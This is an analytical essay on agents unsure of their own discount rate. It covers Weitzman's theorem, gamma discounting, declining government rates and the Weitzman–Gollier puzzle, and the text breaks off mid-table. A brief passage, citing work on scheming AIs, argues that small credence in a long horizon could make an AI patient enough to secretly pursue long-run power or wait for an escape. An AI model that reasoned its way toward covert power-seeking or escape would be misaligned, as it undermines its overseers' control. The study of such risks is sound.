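# Uncertainty over an agent's own discount rate and the pull toward patient power accumulation

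## What it means for an agent to be unsure of its own discount rate

A discount rate measures how much less an agent values an outcome for every year, or every step, that it has to wait. Economists use discount rates to compare costs today with benefits decades away, and the choice of rate can decide the comparison by itself. At 5 percent a year, a benefit worth $100 in fifty years' time counts for about $9 now. At 1 percent it counts for about $61. Computer scientists put the same device into artificial agents that learn from rewards. (An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses among actions for the sake of their outcomes: a person, a government, a program.)

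Nearly all of these models give the agent a single discount rate, which it knows. But an agent can be unsure how much it cares about later outcomes, as people often are, and still have to choose. One natural way to choose is to score each plan under every rate the agent might have, then weight the scores by how likely each rate seems. Agents that do this tend to act like the most patient version of themselves when the consequences are far enough off, even if they think that version is unlikely. On a common view, patient agents also have more reason than impatient ones to gather resources and keep their options open. If both claims hold, an agent's doubt about its own patience is enough to pull it toward accumulating power. Both claims hold only under certain conditions, and most of the dispute is about those conditions.

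### Discounting, horizons and policies

The *discount factor*, γ (the Greek letter gamma), is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The weights compound, so a reward two steps away counts γ² and a reward three steps away γ³. The agent values a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, rewards of 10 at three successive steps are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 in total. The discount rate expresses the same discounting as a percentage. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, interpret (1−γ)/γ as an interest rate, so γ = 0.99 gives a rate of about 1 percent per step and γ = 0.5 gives 100 percent. A patient agent therefore has a high discount factor and a low discount rate.

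Another reason to discount is mathematical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in a task without end, the total discounted reward stays finite if the rewards are bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1. Without discounting, two plans can both have infinite total reward, so comparing their totals does not show which is better.

The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that an agent with discount factor γ looks ahead. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, though a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37 percent of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1 percent. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds under a range of factors and labelled each factor by its effective horizon, such as 2 steps for 0.5, 16 for about 0.94, and 512 for 0.998. The best horizon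 varied with the task. Agents that foraged for scattered items did best with 16 or 32 steps, and agents that had to reach a large prize before it vanished did best with 128. Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that for any effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each state, and the rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. It may change with the time step and may involve chance, so "turn left until step ten, then right" and "turn left with probability 0.3" are both policies. The best policy for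 a given γ has the highest expected discounted total reward.

### The spend-or-build game

A small MDP, the spend-or-build game, shows how much an agent's best choice can depend on γ. The agent can either spend or build. Spending gives a reward of 1, and the agent faces the same choice at the next step. Building gives 0 once, then 1.5 at every later step, with no further choices. A firm is in roughly this position when it can pay out its profit every year or give up one year's profit to buy a better machine.

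Spending forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1−γ). Building at once forgoes the first reward and brings in 1.5 at every later step, which comes to 1.5γ/(1−γ). For an agent with γ = 0.5 and an agent with γ = 0.99 the values are:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Spend forever | Build at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 148.5 |

The two agents agree on every fact about the game, but the impatient agent prefers to spend forever and the patient agent prefers to build. An agent with γ = 2/3, a horizon of three steps, is indifferent between the two. For both the impatient and the patient agent, a policy in between, such as spending ten times and then building, scores between the two extremes.

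Thresholds like this one are typical. Dewanto and Gallagher describe Smallwood's 1966 result that, in a finite MDP, the range of discount factors divides into finitely many intervals, with a single policy optimal throughout each. They also describe Blackwell optimal policies, which stay optimal for every γ from some critical value up to 1. In the spend-or-build game, building is the Blackwell optimal policy, and an agent with γ = 0.9999 acts the same way as an agent with γ = 0.7.

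In the spend-or-build game, greater patience favours the delayed reward, but this is not true of every game. Samiei and colleagues use two forks as illustrations. In one, the left branch pays 10 at once and the right branch pays 200 four steps later. As γ rises, an agent switches from left to right somewhere between γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5 and never switches back, much as in spend-or-build. In the other, the left branch again pays 10 at once, but the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. Agents with γ between about 0.28 and 0.72 go right. More impatient agents go left because the 50 is too far off, and more patient agents go left because they give more weight to the later loss.

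### Interest, survival and caring

"Unsure of the discount rate" can mean three things. An agent's *credence* in a possibility is the probability it gives to that possibility.

An agent may be unsure about the world's interest rate. A government that weighs a dam against other investments discounts the dam's later benefits because money invested elsewhere would have grown in the meantime, but nobody knows what investments will return over the next two centuries. This is uncertainty about the economy, and a government could have it while knowing exactly how much it cares about its citizens' grandchildren.

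An agent may also be unsure how long it will survive. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a philosophical justification for a constant γ in which the agent dies with probability 1−γ at each step and has no interest in what happens afterwards. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea. If the agent knows its *hazard rate*, the risk of death per step, its chance of surviving t steps is γᵗ and it discounts in the ordinary way. If it does not know the hazard rate, it has to average over the possible rates, and its discount rate is no longer constant. For one natural probability distribution over hazard rates with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1+kt). With k = 0.1, the chance of surviving to t = 100 is 9 percent, compared with less than a hundredth of a percent for a known hazard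 rate of 0.1.

The third possibility, which this section covers, is that the agent doesn't know how much it cares about later outcomes. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government deciding on a carbon tax. Its members know everything relevant about what the tax would do. It would make people alive now worse off and future people better off by a larger amount. They still don't know what to do, because they don't know how to weigh future people's interests against those of people alive today, and no forecast would resolve that.

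Dewanto and Gallagher group short-sighted tastes and interest rates together as the time value of rewards. This loses nothing when γ is known. The algebra stays the same even when γ is unknown. In *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017) model a decision-maker who is unsure which discount function is appropriate by taking the probability-weighted average of the possible functions. They note that the same formula also covers an unknown hazard rate, and a planner who acts for many people with different rates.

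Being unsure of its survival chance differs from being unsure how much it cares about later rewards, both in what the agent can learn and in how it can compare value across hypotheses. Take an agent that gives equal credence to a survival chance of 0.5 per step and to one of 0.99. Surviving ten steps had a chance of about 1 in 1,000 under the first hypothesis and 90 percent under the second, so an agent still alive after ten steps should be 99.9 percent sure of the second. But its survival is no evidence of how much it *cares* about later rewards. If the agent is unsure only of its survival chance, a reward it lives to collect is worth the same whatever that chance is, so the values it calculates under each hypothesis share a unit. If it is unsure how much it cares, it is much less obvious that one unit of value under the patient hypothesis equals one unit under the impatient one.

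Engineers face a problem that looks similar. The method Samiei and colleagues propose keeps separate value estimates for several discount factors and learns how much weight to give each one in each state. But it adjusts those weights by how well the combined estimate predicts total *undiscounted* reward. This gives the designers a standard independent of the candidate factors, so they can find out by trial and error which factors serve it. An agent unsure how much it ultimately cares about the future has no such standard, because it is unsure what the standard should be.

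An agent that does not know its own discount factor may not have one. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether AI systems would feign good behaviour during training, observes that people are often some mixture of uncertain and hazy about what they ultimately value, and that they seek power or keep their options open without a clear idea of what for. An uncertain agent has a discount factor that it hasn't found, so credences over the possible values are a sensible way to describe it, whereas a hazy agent may not have one yet, in which case a list of probabilities is falsely precise. One might also worry that credences don't apply because no chance process decides how much one ought to care. MacAskill and colleagues compare this with the thousandth digit of π. Chance does not settle that digit either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a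 bet that returns $1 if it is a 7.

### The argument in four steps

Each discount factor that the agent thinks may be its own is a *candidate*. *Averaging* means scoring each plan under every candidate and adding the scores, weighted by credence. The argument from doubt to power then runs:

1. The agent has credences over several candidates.
2. It chooses by averaging.
3. The most patient candidate then dominates its long-run choices.
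4. A patient agent gathers power.

The case for averaging rests mostly on problems with the alternatives. An agent could act on its most probable candidate, but which candidate that is depends on how finely the candidates are divided. Suppose the agent gives 40 percent to γ = 0.99 and 60 percent to "about 0.5", so it spends. If it then splits "about 0.5" into 0.49 and 0.51, with 30 percent each, 0.99 becomes the most probable candidate and the agent builds, though it has learned nothing of substance. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection to following one's favourite moral theory. It applies at least as strongly here, because a range of discount factors can always be divided more finely.

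The agent could instead pick the option most likely to be right. Under that rule it still spends, even after the relabelling, but the rule ignores the stakes. Judged by γ = 0.99, spending forever loses 48.5, while judged by γ = 0.5, building loses 0.5. MacAskill and colleagues hold that a reasonable chooser trades off probability against stakes, just as with ordinary risks, provided the stakes are comparable across theories. Comparing 48.5 with 0.5 therefore requires a *common scale*, on which a reward of 1 received now is worth the same under both values of γ.

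If we accept that scale, the patient candidate needs very little credence to change the agent's choice. With even odds, spending forever scores 51 and building at once scores 75. Building at once scores higher whenever the credence in γ = 0.99 exceeds 1 in 98, just over 1 percent. A slight chance of being patient can therefore change what the agent does even when it barely changes the average discount factor. At 2 percent credence the average factor is 0.51, and an agent with that single factor would spend. But the average score is 3.96 for spending forever and 4.44 for building at once. The patient candidate has this much influence because its scores are large, since it gives substantial weight to rewards so distant that the impatient candidate gives them almost none. With even credences, the average weight on a reward ten steps away is 0.45, and practically all of it comes from γ = 0.99.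 The economist Martin Weitzman proved the general result in 1998 that the averaged discount rate falls toward the lowest candidate rate as the date moves further into the future.

The claim that patience leads an agent to accumulate power needs separate support. The usual source is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Building in the spend-or-build game is investment, and could be called power only in a limited sense.

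Carlsmith lists a long enough time horizon among the conditions for an AI to secretly work toward long-run power. A model that cares only about the next six months has no reason to wait for an escape that it cannot attempt for a year. But if a model unsure of its own horizon averaged over the possible horizons on a common scale, even a small credence in a long one might make it patient enough to meet this condition.

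## Weitzman's proof: averaging over interest rates favours the lowest

The best-known proof that the most patient possibility dominates distant choices is in Weitzman's (1998) paper on interest rates, *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. Weitzman was uneasy about discounting the distant future at a constant rate, and he thought most economists were too. At 4 percent a year, a catastrophe 400 years from now counts for less than a fiftieth as much as the same catastrophe 300 years from now, but almost nobody feels such a large difference between dates so remote. His answer was to account for the planner's uncertainty about what the interest rate will be centuries ahead.

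The interest rate here is the return on capital, which Weitzman thought was as hard to foresee as computers and airplanes were a century earlier. Some unimagined technology might push returns up, or people might end up crowded, polluted and disappointed in their rate of progress. The unknowns he listed behind the long-run rate also include the rate of pure time preference, meaning how much less people care about a benefit merely because it comes later. The proof takes the spread of possible rates as given, so it holds whatever the source of the uncertainty.

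### The model and the proof

Suppose the future may follow any of n scenarios. Scenario j has probability pⱼ, and in it the interest rate at time t is rⱼ(t). The rates may all start close to today's rate, but each eventually settles at its own long-run level, which may be zero but not negative. Compound interest then fixes what a dollar at time t is worth today in scenario j:

aⱼ(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ rⱼ(s) ds)

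If the rate is constant at rⱼ, the discount factor for time t is e^(−rⱼt), the continuous-time counterpart of γᵗ. An annual rate of 1 percent corresponds to γ = 0.990 per year, and a rate of 7 percent to γ = 0.932.

The planner must decide now, before learning which scenario is the true one, and so takes the average of the factors:

A(t) = Σ pⱼaⱼ(t)

This is the expected present value of a dollar at time t, provided the project is small relative to the economy and its payoffs are uncorrelated with how the economy turns out. The *certainty-equivalent rate* R(t) is the rate at which A(t) shrinks at time t:

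R(t) = −A′(t)/A(t)

Each aⱼ shrinks at the rate rⱼ, so aⱼ′ = −rⱼaⱼ, and adding up the scenarios gives A′(t) = −Σ pⱼrⱼ(t)aⱼ(t). Dividing by −A(t) gives

R(t) = Σ wⱼ(t)rⱼ(t), where wⱼ(t) = pⱼaⱼ(t)/A(t)

The weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so R(t) is a weighted mean of the scenario rates. At t = 0 every discount factor aⱼ equals 1, so the weights equal the probabilities and R(0) is the probability-weighted mean of the rates. At later dates each scenario's weight is proportional to its probability multiplied by its discount factor aⱼ(t).

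Now let scenario 1 be the one with the lowest long-run rate, and compare any other scenario with it:

wⱼ(t)/w₁(t) = (pⱼ/p₁) exp(−∫₀ᵗ [rⱼ(s) − r₁(s)] ds)

Since rⱼ eventually stays above r₁ by at least a fixed amount, the integral grows without limit and the ratio goes to zero. The weight on scenario 1 therefore approaches 1, and R(t) approaches the lowest long-run rate. Weitzman (2009) writes in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* that the higher rates "discount themselves exponentially out of existence".

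Weitzman's planner has learned nothing about which scenario is true. Scenario 1 is as probable as before, and it has nearly all the weight at year 200 only because the other scenarios place almost no value on that year. The weights look like probabilities revised on evidence because the algebra is the same as for an agent that survives many steps and infers that its hazard rate must be low.

When the scenario rates are constant, Weitzman also shows how fast R(t) falls:

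R′(t) = −Σ wⱼ(t)(rⱼ − R(t))²

The right-hand side is minus the weighted variance of the rates. R(t) therefore falls quickly while the weight is spread across scenarios with different rates, and levels off when one scenario has nearly all of it.

### Rates of 1 percent and 7 percent

The table below assumes a constant discount rate that is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent. The average rate is the single constant rate that would give the averaged discount factor over the whole period up to date t, and R(t) is the rate that applies at date t.

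| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Averaged factor | Average rate | R(t) | Factor at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.56% | 3.13% | 0.670 |
| 30 | 0.741 | 0.122 | 0.432 | 2.80% | 1.85% | 0.301 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.69% | 1.01% | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.0000008 | 0.068 | 1.35% | 1.00% | 0.0003 |

A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $368,000 today at 1 percent and $912 at 7 percent, so its expected value is about $184,000. A planner who averaged the rates and discounted at 4 percent would value it at $18,000, a tenth as much. The 7 percent scenario accounts for only 0.25 percent of the expected value.

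The average rate approaches 1 percent more slowly than R(t) does. Once the 7 percent scenario adds almost nothing to the average, the averaged factor is about ½e^(−0.01t). The ½ remains because there is still an even chance that the benefit is worth practically nothing. The average rate is then 1 percent plus about 69/t percentage points, or 1.69 percent at 100 years and 1.35 percent at 200.

Even a very improbable low rate eventually dominates. If the 1 percent rate has a probability of 1 in 100, it has half of the weight after about 77 years and 80 percent after 100. If its probability is 1 in a million, ten thousand times smaller, it reaches half only about 150 years later, after about 230 years. The lowest rate the planner includes therefore matters a good deal. Adding a third scenario at 0.5 percent, even with a tiny probability, changes which rate eventually dominates, and few people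 can say with confidence where their list of possible rates should stop.

But a small probability of the low rate does reduce the present value. If that probability is 1 in 100, a $1 million benefit in a century is worth about $4,600 today, compared with $184,000 at even odds. Most of the $4,600 comes from the low-rate scenario, but a planner with other uses for the money today may still ignore that scenario.

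### How much ordinary discounting survives

Weitzman was explicit about this limit. He asked the reader to imagine that everyone knows the interest rate in the near future but nobody knows it in the distant future. Suppose the rate is 4 percent for the next 50 years and then either 1 percent or 7 percent, with equal chances. A benefit in year 150 then has a discount factor of about 0.025, and a benefit in year 250 has one of about 0.009. The later benefit is worth 37 percent as much as the earlier one, whereas it would be worth less than 2 percent as much if the rate stayed at 4 percent. But $1 million in year 250 is worth only about $9,200 today, because it is still discounted at 4 percent for the first 50 years.

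The result is therefore strongest when the planner compares one distant date with another. *Weitzman discounting*, a post on the economics blog Pannell Discussions, argues that realistic uncertainty about the rate matters mainly for costs and benefits more than 50 or 100 years away. Most government appraisals cover only about 50 years.

The same limit applies to an agent that is unsure of its own discount factor. The highest discount factor it considers possible easily determines its choice between two distant rewards. That factor determines the choice between a reward now and one later only if the later reward is large enough to make up for the agent's low credence in the factor and the long wait. In the spend-or-build game, a slight credence is enough because building brings rewards at every later step. The factor would have much less influence if the only reward for building were a single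 distant prize of ordinary size.

Weitzman's scenarios are also permanent: each rate, once it has settled, stays where it is. He conceded that if rates drift back very slowly toward a common mean, his result holds for some centuries and then fails. Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues (2014), in *Discounting the Distant Future*, call the original set-up an extreme stylised case and put a more realistic one in its place. In their model the interest rate fluctuates at random around a mean m. If k is the size of the fluctuations and α the strength of the pull back to the mean, the long-run discount rate is

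m − k²/(2α²)

The long-run rate is always below the mean, and further below it when the fluctuations are larger or last longer. Farmer and colleagues fitted the model to between 87 and 318 years of data from each of 14 countries. For nine of them, the long-run rate was positive and on average a quarter below the mean. In the United States it was 2.1 percent, against a mean of 2.6. The other five had negative long-run rates, which they attribute partly to runaway inflation. So for a country like the United States, doubt about interest rates lowers the long-run rate much less than in the two-rate example, where it falls from 4 percent to 1.

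Assuming a permanent rate is more natural for an agent unsure of its own discount factor, since each candidate factor is a fixed number. Weitzman's unit of value, the present dollar, carries over less well, because values calculated under different candidate factors may lack a common scale. Even with money, the choice of a present-day unit can be challenged, since Gollier and Weitzman (2009) describe two seemingly symmetric ways of treating an unknown rate that appear to give opposite results.

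### A survey of economists

The probabilities in these examples are invented, but Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, took his from a survey. He emailed economists with doctorates to ask what real interest rate they would use to weigh the costs and benefits of projects to limit climate change, and 2,160 replied. Their answers ran from −3 percent to 27 percent, with a mean of 3.96 percent and a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. Weitzman found that even if every one of them believes in a constant rate, the spread of their opinions makes the effective rate for society decline significantly over time.

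The method takes its name from the gamma distribution, a family of curves confined to positive numbers, with a long tail to the right, which matched the shape of the replies. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the averaging has an exact solution:

A(t) = (1 + tσ²/μ)^(−μ²/σ²)

R(t) = μ/(1 + tσ²/μ)

The rate starts at the mean and falls toward zero, faster when opinions are more spread out. When σ = μ, the averaged discount factor is 1/(1 + μt), the same hyperbolic curve as for an agent with an unknown hazard rate. With the survey's mean and standard deviation, R(t) is about 1.9 percent at 50 years and 1.2 percent at 100. The average rate over the first hundred years is about 2.1 percent, so a benefit 100 years away has a discount factor of 0.12, six times what a constant rate of 3.96 percent would give.

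Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, refitted the curve to the positive replies alone. The new curve has a narrower spread and gives an average rate of 2.41 percent over 100 years and 1.27 percent over 400. The negative replies are few, but leaving them out greatly changes the long-run rate. If a planner averaged the raw replies, each with a weight of 1 in 2,160, the rate would eventually fall to −3 percent, the lowest reply. A single reply of −3 percent would add about 0.19 to the averaged factor for year 200, seven times the 0.027 that the fitted curve gives for all the positive replies. Weitzman's theorem assumes that no rate is negative, and with this survey the result depends heavily on that assumption.

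Freeman and Groom's main objection is that the right way to combine the economists' replies depends on which question they thought they were answering. Some may have been stating an ethical view about what present people owe to future ones. Asking more of them would then measure the disagreement better without reducing it, so the planner could reasonably keep its full spread, though how to act for people who disagree is contested (majority voting, for example, would select the median rate). Others may have been forecasting the future return on investments. Errors in forecasts of the same quantity partly cancel, so the planner's uncertainty shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate, and the discount rate falls less over long horizons. Even if the 2,160 replies held no more information than 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate would be 72 percent of the short-term rate, against 32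 percent under gamma discounting. The social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from one extra tonne of emissions, is three times as high under gamma discounting as with those 12 forecasts.

An agent unsure how much it cares about the future could be in either position. If it has a definite discount factor and each round of reflection gives it new evidence about its value, its credences should narrow, and the most patient candidate will take longer and longer to dominate the average. If reflection settles nothing, its credences stay fully spread out and the pull toward patience is as strong as in the survey.

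The effect is larger still among the general public. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, used answers about patience and risk from 79,273 people in 76 countries to calculate the social cost of carbon implied by each person's preferences. These costs averaged $30.5 per tonne of carbon, whereas average preferences implied a cost of $5.4. The ratio between the two ranged from 2.7 to 195 in alternative versions of the calculation. The median person's preferences implied a cost of only $7, and 77 percent of respondents had a cost below the average. The spread of patience within a country had no systematic effect. The share of people with no time preference at all raised the average, as one would expect from Weitzman's theorem. The dollar amounts depend on a rough conversion of survey scores into discount rates, which matched the scores to the answers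 of some 200 economists.

### Declining rates in public policy

Several governments now tell their officials to use lower discount rates for more distant years. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, compiles the rules of other countries. The British figures in the table come from HM Treasury's guidance *Discounting* (February 2026). All the rates are net of inflation.

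| Country | Opening rate | Later rates |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 7% | 5.4% from year 31, falling in steps to 3.7% from year 301 |
| Denmark | 3.5% | 2.5% from year 36, 1.5% after year 70 |
| Ireland | 4% | 3.5% from year 31, falling in steps to 1.5% from year 276 |
| Netherlands | 2.8% | 1.8% after year 35 |
| New Zealand | 2% (alongside a flat 8%) | 1.5% from year 31, 1% from year 100 |
| Norway | 4% | 3% from year 41, 2% after year 75 |
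| United Kingdom | 3.5% | 3% from year 31, 2.5% from year 76 to year 125 |

Canada and Sweden keep a flat discount rate. The United States adopted a declining schedule in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke it and return to the 2003 rules, which use rates of 3 and 7 percent.

Weitzman's argument does not account for all of these declines, because it concerns projects whose payoffs are unrelated to the state of the economy and so carry no risk premium. Denmark's rate falls by 2 percentage points, of which 1.5 come from phasing out a risk premium and 0.5 from a lower risk-free rate. Norway's decline divides in the same way.

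The British schedule is closer to Weitzman's reasoning. HM Treasury introduced it in 2003 in the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, and many other governments followed. The stated reason for the declining rate is uncertainty about the future values of its components, which include society's impatience and consumption growth. Under the February 2026 schedule, a benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £51,000 today, compared with £32,000 at a flat 3.5 percent.

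Freeman and Groom's review, delivered in June 2026, found the theoretical case for declining rates robust but the British schedule, which rested on old models and the history of American interest rates, too steep. When they re-estimated the schedule from British consumption between 1830 and 2025, ordinary fluctuations in growth were too mild and short-lived to produce much of a decline. Only uncertainty about which lasting growth regime the country will be in had a substantial effect, and Weitzman assumed this permanent kind of uncertainty. They recommended 3 percent for the first 30 years, 2.5 percent up to year 75 and 2.25 percent up to year 125. The University of York (2026) reports that the government has since lowered the opening rate to 3 percent.

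Freeman and Groom recommend no discount rate for horizons beyond 125 years. They argue that declining schedules become hypersensitive to small changes in assumptions at very long horizons, and that officials should instead set out the effects on people's welfare directly. Weitzman's theorem has the most effect at these horizons, and the answer there depends most on how low a rate the planner is prepared to consider.

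## The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle: the answer depends on the scale of comparison

Weitzman's planner converts a distant benefit into today's dollars under each possible interest rate, then averages the results. The planner could just as well carry today's cost forward to the distant date under each rate and average those results. Christian Gollier (2003) pointed out in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy* that the second method gives nearly the opposite answer.

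Gollier's example is a project that returns a sure 1 percent a year for 200 years. Half of the experts expect the rest of the economy to return 5 percent a year, and the other half expect it to return nothing. A dollar in the project grows to about $7. A dollar invested elsewhere either grows to about $17,000 or stays at $1, for an average of about $8,600. A planner who goes by the average future value therefore rejects the project. Weitzman's planner goes by the average present value and accepts it, because a sure $7 in 200 years has an average present value of more than $3.50, and the project requires only $1.

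### Averaging at the far end

The table applies both methods to the earlier example, in which the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent.

| Years ahead | Rate from averaging present values | Rate from averaging future values | $1 million, present-value method | $1 million, future-value method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.56% | 4.44% | $701,000 | $641,000 |
| 30 | 2.80% | 5.20% | $432,000 | $210,000 |
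| 100 | 1.69% | 6.31% | $184,000 | $1,800 |
| 200 | 1.35% | 6.65% | $68,000 | $1.66 |

The future-value rate at date t is the rate R that solves e^(Rt) = Σ pⱼe^(rⱼt). Over 100 years a dollar grows to $2.72 at 1 percent and to $1,097 at 7 percent, so the average is about $550, and nearly all of it comes from the 7 percent scenario. Higher rates shrink present values and enlarge future values, so as t grows the present-value rate approaches the lowest rate and the future-value rate approaches the highest.

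"I believe that we are both wrong", Gollier wrote of himself and Weitzman, because neither criterion rests on anyone's actual preferences. A planner could also average the rates of return themselves, and would then use 4 percent at every horizon. In Gollier's account, the two methods differ in which generation bears the risk. The future-value method fits a generation that invests a fixed sum and leaves its descendants whatever the investment returns, while the present-value method fits one that guarantees its descendants a fixed sum and pays whatever that costs.

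Hepburn and Groom (2007) traced the conflict to the date to which the planner converts costs and benefits before averaging. If the planner converts both today's cost and the benefit in year 100 into year-50 dollars, the rate in the example is exactly 4 percent. But Freeman (2009) objects in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that Hepburn and Groom's analysis does not determine which date is right.

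### How economists resolved it

A dollar is a bad unit for averaging across scenarios because an extra dollar does more good for poor people than for rich ones. Gollier and Weitzman's *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009) therefore uses welfare instead.

Take a small project that costs δ today and pays ε at date t. In scenario i, let Aᵢ be the welfare from one more dollar today and Bᵢ the welfare from one more dollar at date t. The project is worth doing if

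ε Σ pᵢBᵢ ≥ δ Σ pᵢAᵢ

People who save sensibly keep adjusting until a dollar does them as much good today as it would if they invested it and spent the proceeds at date t. So in every scenario

Aᵢ = Bᵢ e^(rᵢt)

The planner can use this equation to eliminate either Bᵢ or Aᵢ from the inequality. Eliminating Bᵢ leaves an average of the discount factors e^(−rᵢt), as in Weitzman's rule, with each probability multiplied by Aᵢ. Eliminating Aᵢ leaves an average of the growth factors e^(rᵢt), as in Gollier's rule, with each probability multiplied by Bᵢ. Both averages come from the same inequality, so they give the same discount rate. The Aᵢ don't depend on when the benefit arrives, so Weitzman's proof still works with the adjusted probabilities, and the rate falls toward the lowest possible one as t grows.

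The 1 percent and 7 percent example shows how Gollier's rising rate disappears. Suppose welfare is the logarithm of consumption, so that an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. People then consume the same amount today in both scenarios, and Weitzman's formula is exactly right. By year 100, people are about 400 times richer in the 7 percent scenario than in the 1 percent scenario, so an extra dollar does them about 1/400 as much good. The weight on the 7 percent scenario in Gollier's average therefore drops from 50 percent to 0.25 percent, and the average future value of a dollar drops from $550 to $5.42. That corresponds to a rate of 1.69 percent, the same as Weitzman's.

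This resolution assumes that people save optimally in every scenario, that the return on capital does not fall as capital accumulates, and that the true rate becomes known just after the decision and then never changes. In *Should We Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate?*, Gollier (2009) shows that if a new return is instead drawn every year, independently of the year before, the correct discount rate is the same at every horizon. Weitzman's exact formula also requires logarithmic welfare. It gives too high a rate when people are more risk-averse than logarithmic welfare implies, and too low a rate when they are less risk-averse.

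Freeman reaches Weitzman's conclusion with a planner who is risk-neutral, like Weitzman's, but prefers consumption to be spread evenly over time. In Freeman's model nobody can store output, so a high interest rate goes with a future in which people expect to be much richer. Consider a project that turns $1 today into a sure $50 in 100 years. The project fails the future-value rule because investing the $1 in the market would return $550 on average. But most of that $550 arrives in the scenario where people are richest and extra money benefits them least, and the project raises expected welfare. Freeman adds that if two investors hold the same government bills, the future-value rule gives a higher expected payoff to the one with the vaguer forecast, though both know they will end up with the same amount.

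Most economists who have worked on the puzzle accept something like Weitzman's conclusion but disagree about why it holds. Buchholz and Schumacher (2008), in *Discounting the Long-Distant Future*, question the present-value method and instead derive a declining rate from a plausible degree of risk aversion. Traeger (2012), in *What's the Rate?*, objects that Gollier and Weitzman make the two rules agree by letting the probabilities change with the date, a device that "can support almost any discounting formula". In Traeger's analysis, the two rates measure different things. Uncertainty about economic growth makes a sure distant payoff more valuable, which lowers the discount rate. Uncertainty about a project's own return raises its average payoff over long periods, so a sure project needs a higher return to compete.

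Others reject the rule itself. Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, argues that no standard preferences support it in general. Szekeres (2015), in *When should the distant future not be discounted at increasing discount rates?*, calls the policy of declining rates misguided.

### No market in caring

The resolution works because the same welfare function applies in every scenario. Gollier and Weitzman build people's impatience into that function and leave only the return on capital uncertain. A unit of welfare is therefore the same in the 1 percent scenario as in the 7 percent scenario, and the savings equation converts dollars at any date into these units.

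An agent unsure of its own discount factor has a different welfare function under each candidate value. Multiplying every score under γ = 0.99 by ten does not change the ranking of plans under that candidate, so the agent's choices if it were sure of γ = 0.99 would not determine the right multiplier. But the multiplier can change which plan has the highest total when the agent adds those scores to the scores under γ = 0.5.

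A market would help in a different way, by making the agent's doubt about its own patience irrelevant. If the agent in the spend-or-build game could borrow and lend rewards at 1 percent per step, building would be worth 1.5/0.01 = 150 today, and spending forever would be worth 101. The agent should then build under either candidate, and if it turned out to be impatient, it could borrow against the proceeds to enjoy them early. Its doubt affects the choice only because it cannot trade later rewards for earlier ones, and without such trade the economists' resolution has no rate of return to use.

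### Four scales for one choice

The size of the problem is easiest to see if the agent has to choose once, between building now and spending forever. As before, spending is better by 0.5 under γ = 0.5, and building is better by 48.5 under γ = 0.99. Let p be the agent's credence in γ = 0.99, and let a common scale multiply the scores under the two candidates by k₀.₅ and k₀.₉₉. The agent builds if

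p × 48.5 × k₀.₉₉ > (1 − p) × 0.5 × k₀.₅

The threshold credence is therefore the rescaled advantage of spending divided by the sum of the two rescaled advantages.

| What counts equally under both candidates | Advantage of spending at γ = 0.5 | Advantage of building at γ = 0.99 | Build if credence in γ = 0.99 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward now | 0.5 | 48.5 | 1% |
| The total weight on all steps | 0.25 | 0.485 | 34% |
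| The gap between the two options | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A reward at step 10 | 512 | 53.6 | 91% |

The first scale doesn't change the scores, because both candidates already give a reward now a weight of 1. The threshold is therefore still 1 in 98 (0.5/49).

The second scale gives each candidate the same total weight across time. Before scaling, a candidate's weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so the agent multiplies each candidate's score by 1−γ. This factor is 0.5 for the impatient candidate and 0.01 for the patient one, and the threshold is 0.25/0.735. The patient candidate's weight is spread so thinly over time that a reward now has a weight of only 0.01.

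The third scale divides each candidate's scores by the gap between the two options. Both advantages become 1, so the agent follows the more probable candidate.

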